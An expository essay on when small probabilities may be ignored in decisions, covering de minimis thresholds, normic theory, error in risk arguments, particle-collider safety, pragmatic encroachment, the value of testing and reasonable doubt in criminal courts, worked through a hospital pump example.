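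The hospital has this problem on a smaller scale. If it approves 200 devices, ignoring an independent 0.05% chance of a fault in each, it has nearly a 10% chance of approving at least one faulty device. Pruss suggests applying the threshold to a policy instead of to each decision, so that small chances would count if they came up often enough. This would help the hospital, because it could consider what happens if it ignores every 0.05% chance of a fault for ten years. But the suggestion doesn't settle how wide a policy to consider, and Lundgren and Stefánsson think a regulator can't answer that question.

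A threshold can also hide differences between options. In another of Barrington's examples, a clinician may ignore any risk below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of a vaccine has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Adding a certain chemical turns the vaccine bright pink and makes it a hundred times as deadly. Both risks are below the threshold, so she has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose. The threshold also takes no account of how bad the ignored outcome would be. If the chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to work is small enough to ignore, a driver could be equally willing to take a car that would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hit someone.

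Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* has since suggested a repair, in reply to a related objection from Lundgren and Stefánsson about options that are worse in an ignored case and better in none. When two options are tied with the ignored risks left out, people should put those risks back in to break the tie. The clinician would then choose the ordinary vaccine. But the tie has to be exact. If the pink vaccine were a penny cheaper, it would rank higher and the tie-breaker wouldn't apply. Smith also allows people to count every risk if they wish, so the clinician would be entitled, though not required, to choose the pink vaccine.

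Tie-breaking doesn't help at all with Barrington's last case. You have promised not to play the trumpet when your housemate is at home, which happens on one random night a year. You may ignore risks below 1 in 350, so you decide to play. A billionaire friend then offers to pay you $1 billion if your housemate is at home, in return for one cent if he isn't. The bet is worth over $2 million on average, but you refuse it because you treat the probability that he is at home as zero and count only the loss of a cent. Barrington considers using different thresholds for playing and for betting, but finds that no threshold gives the right answer for an act that combines the two, such as playing a trumpet that comes with the bet.

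Thresholds can also make people change their plans for no good reason. Suppose there is only a 4% chance that the hospital will buy the controller, and the board has to decide in advance what to do if it does. The chance of buying a faulty one is 0.08%, so the board ignores the possible fault and plans an immediate release. If the purchase goes ahead, that chance rises to 2% and the board wants a delay, though it has learned nothing about the fault. Kosonen discusses how someone could exploit people with such preferences by offering them a series of trades that ends in a sure loss, and regards this as a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to discount small probabilities.

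In 2016, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued that people who neglect small probabilities must either give up the principle that one option is better than another if it is better in some cases and worse in none, or accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

### Sorting risks by how much explanation they would need

Smith agrees that low probability is the wrong test. Suppose someone draws a ticket from a barrel containing one marked ticket and many blank ones, and will kill an innocent person if the marked ticket comes out. With enough blank tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill someone than a drive to the pharmacy is. Many people would make that drive to fetch painkillers for a friend's headache, but Smith would not hold the lottery for the same purpose, however many tickets it had.

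Smith thinks the difference lies in what would need explaining. If a short drive kills someone, there must be a special explanation, perhaps that the brakes failed or the driver lost consciousness. If the marked ticket is drawn, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to be drawn. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation, given the evidence. He proposes that people may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, but would still use ordinary probabilities to weigh everything else.

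This solves the main part of the splitting problem because degrees of abnormality don't add up as probabilities do. To explain why X or Y happened, it is enough to explain whichever needs less explanation. Writing ab(X) for the degree of abnormality of X, with 0 for the most normal outcomes, Smith's rule is

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y)

If all 40 variants of the double alarm were abnormal enough to ignore, the fault as a whole would be too. So the engineer can't turn a risk that the board must consider into 40 that it may ignore by listing the places in the code where the fault could be. Her list could still include some risks that the board may ignore, if a fault in those places would need much more explanation than a fault elsewhere.

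The same feature causes trouble when many things could go wrong separately. In Smith's example, an earthquake has damaged a building whose roof will fall if any one of its 20 supports fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so a failure would need explaining. By Smith's rule, the roof's collapse is then no more normal than the failure of one support, and someone thinking of moving in might be entitled to ignore the possibility of collapse. But if each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of falling. Smith could set a stricter threshold for this building, but he admits this would seem ad hoc and leaves the problem open.

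In a later exchange, Lundgren and Stefánsson objected that people may have good reason to deal with abnormal conditions. Early Lyme disease may have no symptoms, and high levels of radon in building materials are unusual but dangerous. Smith answered that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore Lyme disease when booking a holiday. If he finds a bite, the disease would need less explanation, and he may have to take it into account. Knowing that building materials usually release little radon doesn't entitle anyone to ignore the possibility that a particular building's materials release a lot. If someone had tested those materials thoroughly and found nothing, high radon would need explaining, and people might be entitled to ignore it.

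The reply about radon also applies to the pump. A record of similar controllers alone would not let the reviewers ignore the double alarm, even if the rate were one in a million instead of one in fifty. A thorough two-alarm test might, since a fault that it missed would be puzzling. The implications of Smith's view for the surname fault are less clear. A pump that froze because of two nurses' names would call for an explanation, but unexpected software bugs are so common that "it was a bug" might be enough.

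Lundgren and Stefánsson also think it is clear that people should never ignore the most extreme risks. Smith disagrees. He imagines a shopper choosing between two shops, one on a road near some diplomatic buildings. Driving there makes her very slightly more likely to crash into an envoy who would have prevented a nuclear war. If she has to count this risk, it could outweigh the prices and the distance, which Smith thinks would be absurd. The dispute is about whether a theory of rational choice should change to fit such judgments, and Lundgren and Stefánsson would rather keep every severe risk in the calculation.

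### When the evidence cannot support so fine a number

Rethink Priorities defends a more modest kind of rounding down, based on the limits of evidence. A player at a well-run casino knows that a roulette wheel has a 1-in-38 chance of landing on 12. Someone who gives a mugger a one-in-a-billion chance of telling the truth is only expressing her uncertainty about the world, and she could hardly say why the chance isn't one in two billion. Rethink Priorities compares this with measuring a board using a ruler marked only in centimetres, which shows that the board is between 10 and 11 cm wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. If evidence cannot distinguish between two probabilities, people may treat them as the same when making a decision, which sometimes means treating a very small one as zero.

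Monton makes a similar point about the mugger. If a mugger promises a billion dollars tomorrow for the dollar in your wallet, another might later offer two billion. Whether you should pay the first could depend on whether the chance of meeting the second is above one in two billion, and nobody can judge that. Monton thinks people should prefer to make life-changing decisions that tiny changes in the probabilities they assign would not reverse.

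Nicholas Smith, another defender of thresholds, argued in 2014 that every practical norm allows some tolerance, just as a builder's plan might allow a board to be up to 2 mm off the stated width. Rethink Priorities worries that this assumes what Smith needs to prove. Builders know that a board within the tolerance works just as well, but critics of thresholds deny that people decide just as well when they ignore small probabilities.

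The limits of evidence are a good reason not to take 0.0015% too seriously, since a different guess about the number of rival faults would have given 0.015%. But this doesn't explain why the reviewers should choose zero over the higher figure. Rethink Priorities discusses a case in which an asteroid threatens to end life on Earth, and a billion people could each launch a missile at moderate cost. Each missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. If everyone rounds this to zero, nobody launches. Rethink Priorities says this sort of case casts the most doubt on rounding down. Its best reply is that people may choose a figure within the range on practical grounds, and here underestimating the chance would be much worse than overestimating it.

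Most safety reviews are like the asteroid case in this respect. The board could lose $50 million if it wrongly ignores the surname fault, but taking the fault seriously by mistake wastes only the price of a test. The board could therefore use a probability of 0.015%, which adds $7,500 to the expected loss, and run the test if it costs less than that.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It argues that people who manage risks have to use rough and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant when people claim that the probability of disaster is far from tiny. The engineer's 2% is also far from tiny, so Pascal's mugging is irrelevant there too.

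### When the calculation itself may be wrong

So far, the small probabilities have been rough guesses. An expert may instead offer a precise calculation that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that it would be naive to adopt this number as one's own credence. The expert has calculated how probable the disaster is if her argument is sound, and she might have made a mistake. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

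P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the expert's argument gives the disaster a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance that it is flawed at 10⁻³. Even if it is flawed, she thinks the disaster is very unlikely and gives it a probability of 10⁻³. The first term of the formula is then just under 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻⁶. Her total is about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

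Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. They cite a study estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in medical journals would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable. An argument can also fail when its arithmetic is correct, because its theory doesn't apply or its model leaves out something important. For example, an asteroid forecast could use the right theory of gravity and still go wrong by ignoring the pull of another planet.

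If an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be far higher than the estimate but only very slightly lower. For ordinary estimates, Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument could just as well have overestimated the risk.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a threshold. A board that ignored risks below one in ten million would ignore a calculated risk of one in a billion, even though it should perhaps put the risk at one in a million. How much this matters depends on the stakes. For the pump, the correction would raise the expected loss from 5 cents to about $50, which is still trivial. For a disaster that could kill a billion people, it would raise the expected number of deaths from one to about a thousand.

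The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of the risk given a flaw. Ord and colleagues use 10⁻³ for illustration, and say this risk is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. If it were 10⁻¹², the correction would hardly matter. When a proof that a bridge is safe contains an error, the bridge is usually still standing, and there were other reasons to think it safe. So the chance of a mistake limits how much reassurance a calculation can give, but people still have to estimate the risk without relying on that calculation.

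### The disaster scenarios for particle colliders

Physicists had to answer this kind of worry before they switched on two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Critics feared that collisions might produce a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Nobody had seen either happen, and no experiment short of running the colliders could test directly whether they would.

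Some of the physicists' answers came from theory. Under conventional theories of gravity, the colliders had far too little energy to make a black hole. Some speculative theories allowed it, but according to Stephen Hawking's theory, such a small black hole would evaporate almost at once. Critics pointed out that nobody had observed a black hole evaporating.

Cosmic rays provided evidence that didn't depend on Hawking. These particles from space have been hitting the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, some with more energy than the colliders can produce, and the Earth is still here. But as with the pump's test log, the value of this record depends on whether it would have revealed the danger. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a collider might make one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Another problem,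 which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted in 2005, is that nobody would be here to discuss such an event if it had destroyed the Earth, so people can't simply count their own survival as evidence of safety.

In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they should stop even a fast-moving black hole. Cosmic rays hit these stars too. If such black holes were dangerous, they should have destroyed many of these stars, but astronomers can see very old ones. This closed much of the gap in the safety argument, but it relies on models of dense stars and of how quickly a black hole would grow inside them.

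*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a study of how courts should handle such risks, reports that physicists had not published a probability for a black-hole disaster at CERN, but that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. The study accepts that anyone could safely ignore a risk that small, but argues that the chance of an error in the estimate is much greater. It quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who wrote in another context that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if its assumptions are much more uncertain.

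Ord and colleagues' formula makes this objection precise. With the same illustrative figures for a flaw, the total risk is about one in a million whether the argument gives 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰, so making the calculated number even smaller would barely change the total.

A second argument can greatly lower the estimated risk if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If the argument from evaporation and the argument from dense stars each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, both would fail only one time in a million. With a risk of 10⁻³ if both failed, the total would fall to about one in a billion. The cosmic-ray evidence was therefore valuable mainly because it would still give people a reason for confidence if Hawking were wrong. The two arguments are probably not fully independent, since the same community of physicists checked both and might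 have overlooked the same thing. CERN's collider has since run for years without a disaster, as people should have expected whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

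## How the stakes change what may be taken for granted

A one-in-a-million risk that might matter for the Earth would be trivial for the pump. The reviewers can work out how probable a fault must be to justify delaying the release by comparing the expected losses from each choice. Let D be the cost of a delay, L the loss from releasing a faulty controller, and p the probability they assign to the fault. Release has an expected loss of p × L, while a delay costs D whether or not the fault exists. Delay is therefore the better choice if p is greater than D/L. If D is $200,000 and L is $50 million, the break-even probability is 0.4%.

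The reviewers began with a 2% probability that the controller was faulty. A clean test would lower this to about 1.4% if the test catches three in ten faulty controllers, and to about 0.2% if it catches nine in ten.

| Credence in the fault | If a fault would cost $50 million | If a fault would cost $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | expected loss $1 million: delay | expected loss $100,000: release |
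| 1.4% | expected loss $700,000: delay | expected loss $70,000: release |
| 0.2% | expected loss $100,000: release | expected loss $10,000: release |

With $5 million at stake, the break-even probability is 4%, so the reviewers would release the pump at a 2% chance of a fault, just as they would if they assumed it had none. This suggests the principle that assuming a possibility is false is harmless if counting it would not change the choice. A de minimis threshold is the same for every decision, but under this principle the board may ignore a 2% chance in one decision and not in another.

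The board has to apply the principle to everything it leaves out, taken together. Suppose the controller might have any of three separate faults, each with a probability of 0.2% and a cost of $50 million, and a single delay would deal with them all. The probability of each fault alone is below 0.4%, so the board could assume it was absent. But the probability of at least one fault is about 0.6%, so the board should delay.

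### Taking things for granted to keep a decision manageable

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, explain why people can't count every possibility, even though a strict Bayesian might say they should. In their example, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a rented DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it will skip his stop and he will owe a $5 late fee. Broadway would cost him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express.

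Renzo has ignored a 1-in-10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. If he includes it, the expected costs become $4.5002 and $3.0003. He still takes the express, but he has to consider four combinations of events instead of two. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number, so twenty questions would give over a million combinations, too many to work through before the shop closes. Ross and Schroeder note that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, accepted that people must treat some uncertain consequences as if they were sure.

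Ross and Schroeder think beliefs serve partly to let people take things for granted when little seems to be at stake. On their account, someone who believes something is disposed to treat it as true automatically in her reasoning, but she stops when the possible harm from being wrong is salient. Relying on beliefs in this way makes reasoning somewhat less accurate but much easier. Wimmer (2021) denies that belief must involve such a disposition.

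Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, uses two Boston Red Sox fans, Sully and Mack, to show how taking something for granted differs from thinking it very probable. Each can choose one of two free bets. One pays $50 if the Red Sox win baseball's World Series this year, and the other pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004, setting aside the possibility that he is mistaken. He sees that the second bet can't do worse than the first and chooses it at once. Mack wonders whether the Red Sox won in 2005 instead. Without setting that possibility aside, he decides that 2004 is very likely and chooses the second bet because it will probably pay more.

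Roger Clarke argues more radically in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* that people's credences depend on which possibilities they take seriously in a context, and that to believe something is to give it a credence of 1 in that context. A reviewer could then give the fault a credence of 0 while planning the nurses' training and 0.02 while deciding on release. Updating by Bayes' rule could never raise her credence from 0, but returning to a context in which she took the fault seriously could. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* rejects this approach, which allows a person's credence to change when her evidence has not.

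It may be simpler to leave her beliefs and credences alone and say that she accepts different things for different purposes, as Bratman proposed. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction, describing belief as a disposition to feel that something is true and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. This account suits a board best, because a board can record what it accepts and for what purpose. Anyone planning to rely on the same premise when the stakes are higher could then see that the board accepted it for a different purpose.

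### Whether higher stakes can take away knowledge

Some philosophers think the stakes also affect what people know. In an example from Ross and Schroeder, Hannah makes three sandwiches, with peanut butter on the left, tuna in the middle and almond butter on the right. The two nut butter sandwiches look the same, but Hannah tells Sarah that the almond butter one is on the right. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah seems to know which sandwich to give her. But suppose the guest is Sarah's nephew Algernon, who has a severe peanut allergy. Sarah gives him the tuna sandwich, which she can recognise by sight. Her evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same in both cases, but many people would say she knows what it is only in the first case.

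Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical matters, such as how bad it would be to be wrong, can affect whether someone knows something. Fantl and McGrath defend it in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology* with the principle that a person knows something only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true. They support this principle by pointing to how people defend their actions. A man who drives home past the grocer's without stopping for yams on the night before Thanksgiving tells his wife, "I know we have them at home". This would be a poor defence if it could be irrational for him to act on what he knows.

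If people can know things without the best possible evidence, as fallibilists hold, then they can lose knowledge because the stakes rise. Fantl and McGrath imagine someone who remembers parking legally on a quiet street, and then hears that the police are about to ticket illegally parked cars there for the first time. Her memory is as good as before, but it may no longer be rational for her to act on it without checking. If so, she no longer knows that her car is legally parked.

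Suppose the pump's controller is in fact sound and, after a good test, the reviewers put the probability of a fault at 0.2%. If a fault would cost $50 million, they may release the pump, and the principle allows that they know it is sound. If a fault would cost $500 million, the break-even probability is 0.04%, so they should delay. According to the principle, they then don't know that the pump is sound, even though they have the same test log.

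Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, reverse this explanation. They think the reviewers shouldn't act as if the pump were sound, since they don't know that it is. Their rule is to treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it. Suppose you have a lottery ticket worth $2 on average, and you sell it for $5 on the ground that it will lose. You have made the right choice for a bad reason, because you don't know that it will lose. The same is true of a surgeon who performs a risky but worthwhile operation, reasoning that the patient will not die.

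This rule conflicts with the principle that a harmless assumption is acceptable. If a fault would cost $5 million and there were a 2% chance of one, the board would be right to release rather than delay, but Hawthorne and Stanley would not let it justify this by saying there was no fault. It would have to say that the risk was worth taking. The difference matters after the decision. A surgeon who had assumed that the patient would survive might not have blood ready, and a hospital that read "no fault" in the board's minutes might rely on it in a ward where far more was at stake.

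Hawthorne and Stanley also object that Fantl and McGrath's approach is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can extend their knowledge by deduction. If the approach is right, the reviewers in the case of the three faults might know of each fault that it is absent and still not know that all three are absent.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to Hawthorne and Stanley's rule. He says people often don't know which option will turn out best, and can only choose one with a reasonably high chance of success and fairly small downsides. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* suggests that the rule is controversial mainly because it doesn't let people act on anything less than knowledge. Rich (2023), in *Knowledge in real-world contexts*, sees less of a conflict, because people can have knowledge about what is uncertain. Scientists who advise on rising seas can report the range their models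 predict and how likely they think each level is, without claiming to know the exact level. Similarly, the reviewers can know that about one in fifty similar controllers has the fault, and base their decision on that.

A more basic objection is that the stakes affect what people should do, not what they believe or know. Ross and Schroeder assume for the sake of argument that the stakes can affect knowledge, but they reject theories that define believing something as having enough confidence to act on it. On these theories, a change in the stakes can change what someone believes. In their example, Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. The theories imply that she would stop believing it as soon as someone offered her the bet.

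In 2005, Weatherson proposed a theory of this kind, on which a person believes something if assuming it would not change her preferences among the options that matter. This defines belief by something like the principle about harmless assumptions. Ross and Schroeder point out that many assumptions are harmless only because nothing depends on them. Hardly anyone's choices depend on whether Salvador Dalí's moustache was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long, so almost any credence that it was would be high enough to act on. Weatherson's theory also requires a credence above 0.5, but someone who knows that a coin has a 50.05% chance of landing heads needn't believe that it will. A board likewise has a reason to use a harmless assumption, but its harmlessness is not evidence that it is true.

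Weatherson has since revised his view. His character Stubbie relies on the Melbourne street directory even for hiking, although he knows it leaves out many of the trails. Stubbie's beliefs therefore don't change with his purposes, but Weatherson thinks they ought to. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, also let practical factors shift a kind of threshold for belief, but not in the way defenders of encroachment propose.

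Purists, who think that knowledge depends only on things like evidence and reliability, can say that Sarah knows which sandwich is on the right but shouldn't risk Algernon's life on it. Purists and their opponents agree that she should give him the tuna. Most of them would also agree that a bigger loss does not make a fault more probable, so the board can decide about the pump without settling what knowledge is.

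### How far to look for errors

Gardiner, in *Relevance and Risk*, likewise separates whether someone knows something from whether her evidence is good enough to act on. In one example, three people drive past a bank on Friday, see a long queue and think of coming back on Saturday. Loren's rent isn't due for two weeks. If the other two don't deposit their pay by Saturday evening, Middy will have to pay an $80 overdraft fee and Hiram may be evicted. All three remember seeing customers there on a Saturday some months ago.

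That memory is enough for Loren, because it deals with the most ordinary way she could be wrong, that the bank opens only on weekdays. Middy should also consider that the bank may have changed its hours, so she should read the sign as she passes. Hiram should consider that the sign may be out of date. Gardiner argues that as a mistake becomes more serious, people must address more remote possibilities of error before they act.

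In Gardiner's sense, a person addresses a possibility when her evidence eliminates some versions of it and the rest are remote enough to disregard at the current stakes. A clean log from a good two-alarm test eliminates most versions of the double alarm, but not the version in which the rig was broken. If little were at stake, the reviewers could disregard that version. With $50 million at stake, they might first run the test on a controller they know loses alarms, to see whether the rig reports the loss.

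Gardiner measures remoteness by more than probability. A possibility may be close because it is a common source of error, because some evidence points to it, or because many competent people take it seriously. Professions may also differ in what they can disregard. A grief counsellor can accept that a child died in a trampoline accident, but a police investigator has to consider whether someone killed the child. Merely mentioning a possibility doesn't bring it closer. By these standards, the double alarm is fairly close because similar controllers have had that fault, while the surname fault is remote.

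Gardiner's approach can disagree with a calculation of probabilities. A fair twenty-sided die has a 95% chance of landing below twenty, but nothing in the evidence addresses the possibility of a twenty. For a board, the main weakness of her approach is that it doesn't specify how much further to look if the loss doubles. The break-even formula does, because it halves the probability the board can tolerate. But the formula is useful only if the reviewers have some idea of the probability. Under Gardiner's approach, reviewers who distrust the figure of 0.0015% can still ask whether the surname fault is a normal source of error.

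### Whether the board has to do the sum anyway

The principle about harmless assumptions is meant to save effort, but it seems that the reviewers have to take a possibility into account to find out whether doing so would change their choice. Ross and Schroeder reply that people cannot always reason about what to leave out before leaving it out. If that reasoning also left things out, it would need reasoning of its own, and so on without end. If it left nothing out, it would be as unmanageable as the original problem. People must therefore leave some things out automatically.

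The board can also save effort by calculating the break-even probability first, because it depends only on the costs and not on how likely any fault is. The reviewers then need careful estimates only for faults whose probability might be near 0.4%. Their figure for the surname fault is more than 250 times smaller, so even if the guess behind it is a hundred times too low, the fault would not justify a $200,000 delay.

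This shortcut works only for possibilities that somebody has noticed. Sarah stops relying on her habit of trusting Hannah because she knows about Algernon's allergy. If nobody has told a board that a ward depends on the second alarm, nothing prompts the board to do the same.

Rich thinks this is the hardest part of acting on what one knows. Any fact could turn out to matter to any choice. In an example she borrows, the price of tea in China could affect whether a baby in England cries on Saturday, if the baby's father has invested in Chinese tea, reads the business news every Saturday morning and flies into a rage when it is bad. Nobody can check every fact for such connections, so nobody can be sure they left out nothing that mattered.

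Rich therefore suggests judging how people choose what to consider. A decision is suspect if others could be expected to criticise it and the person who made it could not defend it with what she knew. In her example, Esther and Frana discuss the weather and choose a picnic, although they have promised to cook for a friend's birthday. Everything they said about the weather may be true, but they would have no answer to someone who mentioned the birthday. Rich also draws on Fabienne Peter, who proposes in her work on political debate that people should have to respond to the reasons others give.

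This works well for the two possibilities raised about the pump. A chair who set aside the double alarm because the test file was empty would have no good answer when the engineer cited the record. If the colleague complained about the surname fault, the board could reply that he had given no reason to suspect it, and that it would not justify a delay even if it were much more likely.

The procedure is less reliable if everyone involved has overlooked the same thing, or if one side knows much more than the other. Rich gives the example of a person who knows more about nutrition and gets the dinner she wants by mentioning only the facts that favour it. A manufacturer could do the same to a hospital. Rich also reports that people who expect to justify a choice tend to pick one that is easy to justify, even if it is worse. For a safety board, the easy choice to justify will often be to delay.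 She acknowledges that researchers have done little to work out what makes one framing of a decision better than another. The board can use her procedure to tell when it owes someone an answer, but it often needs to know the stakes and probabilities to judge whether the answer is good.

### What it is worth paying to find out

Besides releasing or delaying the controller, the board could test it first, then release it if the log is clean and delay if the log is bad. Suppose the test catches nine faulty controllers in ten and never flags a sound one. The board then has a 1.8% chance of getting a bad result and paying $200,000 for a delay, which adds $3,600 to the expected cost. It also has a 0.2% chance of releasing a faulty controller that passed the test, which adds $100,000. The total is $103,600, compared with $200,000 for delaying without a test, so the test is worth up to $96,400.

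A test that caught only three in ten faulty controllers would not help with this decision. After a clean result, the reviewers would still put the chance of a fault at 1.4%, so they would delay whatever the log showed. To be useful here, the test has to catch at least just over 80% of faulty controllers.

The option to test also changes what the board may take for granted. If a fault has a 2% chance and would cost $5 million, the expected loss from release is $100,000, and the board should prefer release to delay. The nine-in-ten test would reduce the expected cost to $13,600, so the board should pay up to $86,400 for it. An assumption that is harmless when choosing between two options, such as release and delay, can therefore be expensive if it stops people from considering a third, such as testing.

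People criticise one another for checking too little and for checking too much. In an example from Rich, Chuck feels slightly unwell during the COVID-19 pandemic and visits his frail grandmother without taking a rapid test, because he finds the tests painful and inconvenient. His sister is furious, although he turns out to have had only a cold. In an example from Fantl and McGrath, Sue misses work on a very hot day to make sure her father's air conditioner is on, and he tells her that she knew he would turn it on. Fantl and McGrath suggest that her best defence would be that he sometimes forgets and that people die in such heat.

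Even cheap checks become expensive if there are enough of them. The reviewers guessed that people could name a thousand faults as plausible as the surname fault, each adding $750 to the expected loss. If testing for each one cost $2,000, the hospital would spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $750,000. The $200,000 delay would not remove these faults either, because it covers only finding and fixing the double alarm. A trial on one ward might be better value, because it could reveal many faults at once.

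Delay can also harm patients, who stay on the old pumps while the hospital waits. Suppose the hospital finds from its records that, during this time, the old pumps would cause $1 million of harm that the new ones would prevent. The delay would then cost $1.2 million and the break-even probability would rise to 2.4%, so at 2% the board should release the pump rather than delay it. The nine-in-ten test would still be worth up to $878,400, provided that running it did not hold up the release.

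## How criminal courts separate reasonable from speculative doubts

Unlike the hospital's board, which can order another test before it decides, a criminal court usually has to decide on whatever evidence the parties bring, and it must either convict or acquit. According to Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, courts in many countries may convict only if the evidence supports guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Ho (2025), in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don’t Believe to Be Guilty?*, adds that a court acquits both when the evidence disproves guilt and when it is inconclusive.

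A defence lawyer can win by getting the jury to take seriously one way in which her client might be innocent, without having to show that he is. Since a lawyer can nearly always think of another such possibility, judges have had to say which ones count as reasonable doubts.

### What judges say about conjecture

In *Hopt v. Utah* (1887), the United States Supreme Court approved a trial judge's definition of reasonable doubt in a case where the jury had convicted a man of murder. The judge had told jurors that they had no reasonable doubt if they felt an abiding conviction of guilt that they would be willing to act on in the weightier matters of their own lives. The Court said that there is no absolute certainty outside the exact sciences and direct observation, and that "persons of speculative minds" can suggest some other possibility in almost every case. It said jurors should not let such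 suggestions lead them away from convincing proof. Gardiner, in *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, quotes the legal writer Thomas Starkie, who took a stronger view earlier in the century. Starkie thought that jurors who acquitted because of "remote conjecture" virtually violated their oath.

The comparison with private life is a questionable guide, because people marry, change jobs and move house while quite unsure how things will turn out. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made this criticism in *Victor v. Nebraska* (1994), in which the Supreme Court reviewed the jury instructions in two death-penalty cases. The Nebraska judge had described a reasonable doubt as "actual and substantial" and said it could arise from the evidence or from the State's lack of evidence, but not from "mere possibility, from bare imagination, or from fanciful conjecture".

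The defendant, Clarence Victor, argued that the word "substantial" would lead jurors to acquit only if their doubt was large. Four years earlier, the Court had reversed a Louisiana conviction after a judge equated reasonable doubt with "grave uncertainty". This time it upheld the instruction, because the instruction contrasted a substantial doubt with an imagined one, which made it clear that "substantial" meant real. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor quoted the defence lawyer in the other case, who had conceded to the jury that a planet could be made of blue cheese, but said this wasn't the sort of possibility they were there to discuss.

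The Court thus distinguished whether a doubt has grounds from how large it is. Jurors can have good grounds for a doubt and still think the accused is very probably guilty. Similarly, the engineer has good grounds for her doubt about the pump, even though a fault is only 2% likely.

The Nebraska judge also allowed for doubts that arise from missing evidence. The Supreme Court of Canada explained how this can happen in *R. v. Villaroman* (2016). Oswald Villaroman took his laptop to a repair shop, where a technician found child pornography on it. The prosecution asked the trial judge to infer from the circumstances that Villaroman had knowingly possessed it. Canadian courts once held that, in such cases, any innocent explanation had to rest on proven facts. Justice Thomas Cromwell, writing for the Court, rejected this requirement because it would force the accused to prove something. An innocent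 explanation can rest on a gap in the evidence, but it must come from "logic and experience applied to the evidence or the absence of evidence", not speculation.

Cromwell describes a person who looks out of the window, sees a wet road and concludes that it has been raining. If she then notices that the pavements are dry, or hears what could be a street-cleaning machine, she should reconsider.

He admitted that it isn't always easy to tell a plausible theory from speculation. If the police in another case never asked who else used a laptop, jurors may reasonably wonder whether a flatmate did, because they know that flatmates borrow each other's computers. They have no comparable experience of burglars who break in only to download files. In Villaroman's case, the appeal court had found gaps in the evidence and acquitted him. The Supreme Court overturned the acquittal, holding that the appeal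 judges had in effect retried the case. The judge or jury at trial must decide whether an alternative explanation is reasonable enough to raise a doubt.

### Defences that need some evidence first

In English law and the systems that grew out of it, several defences carry an evidential burden, including self-defence, duress and automatism (acting without conscious control). The judge leaves such a defence to the jury only if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to think that it might be true. The evidence can come from any witness, including one the prosecution called. Once there is enough, the prosecution must disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

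George Bratty failed to meet this burden. He had strangled a young woman, and said that a sort of blackness had come over him. The trial judge let the jury consider insanity but not automatism as a separate defence, and the House of Lords upheld that decision in *Bratty v. Attorney-General for Northern Ireland* (1961). Lord Denning said that the accused's word would rarely be enough to raise automatism without medical evidence, since anyone can claim to have had a blackout.

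If a man stabs another in a fight and a bystander testifies that the other man reached for a knife first, that testimony is enough to put self-defence before the jury. The accused doesn't have to show that he probably acted in self-defence. The jurors must acquit him if they think it reasonably possible that he did, even if they think it more likely that he was the aggressor.

Criminal courts require a little evidence for a defence before the jury considers it, and then require the prosecution to disprove it. Prosecutors would otherwise have to disprove duress, sleepwalking and every other excuse in every trial. The accused doesn't have to prove the defence, because he could then go to prison for lacking proof of something true.

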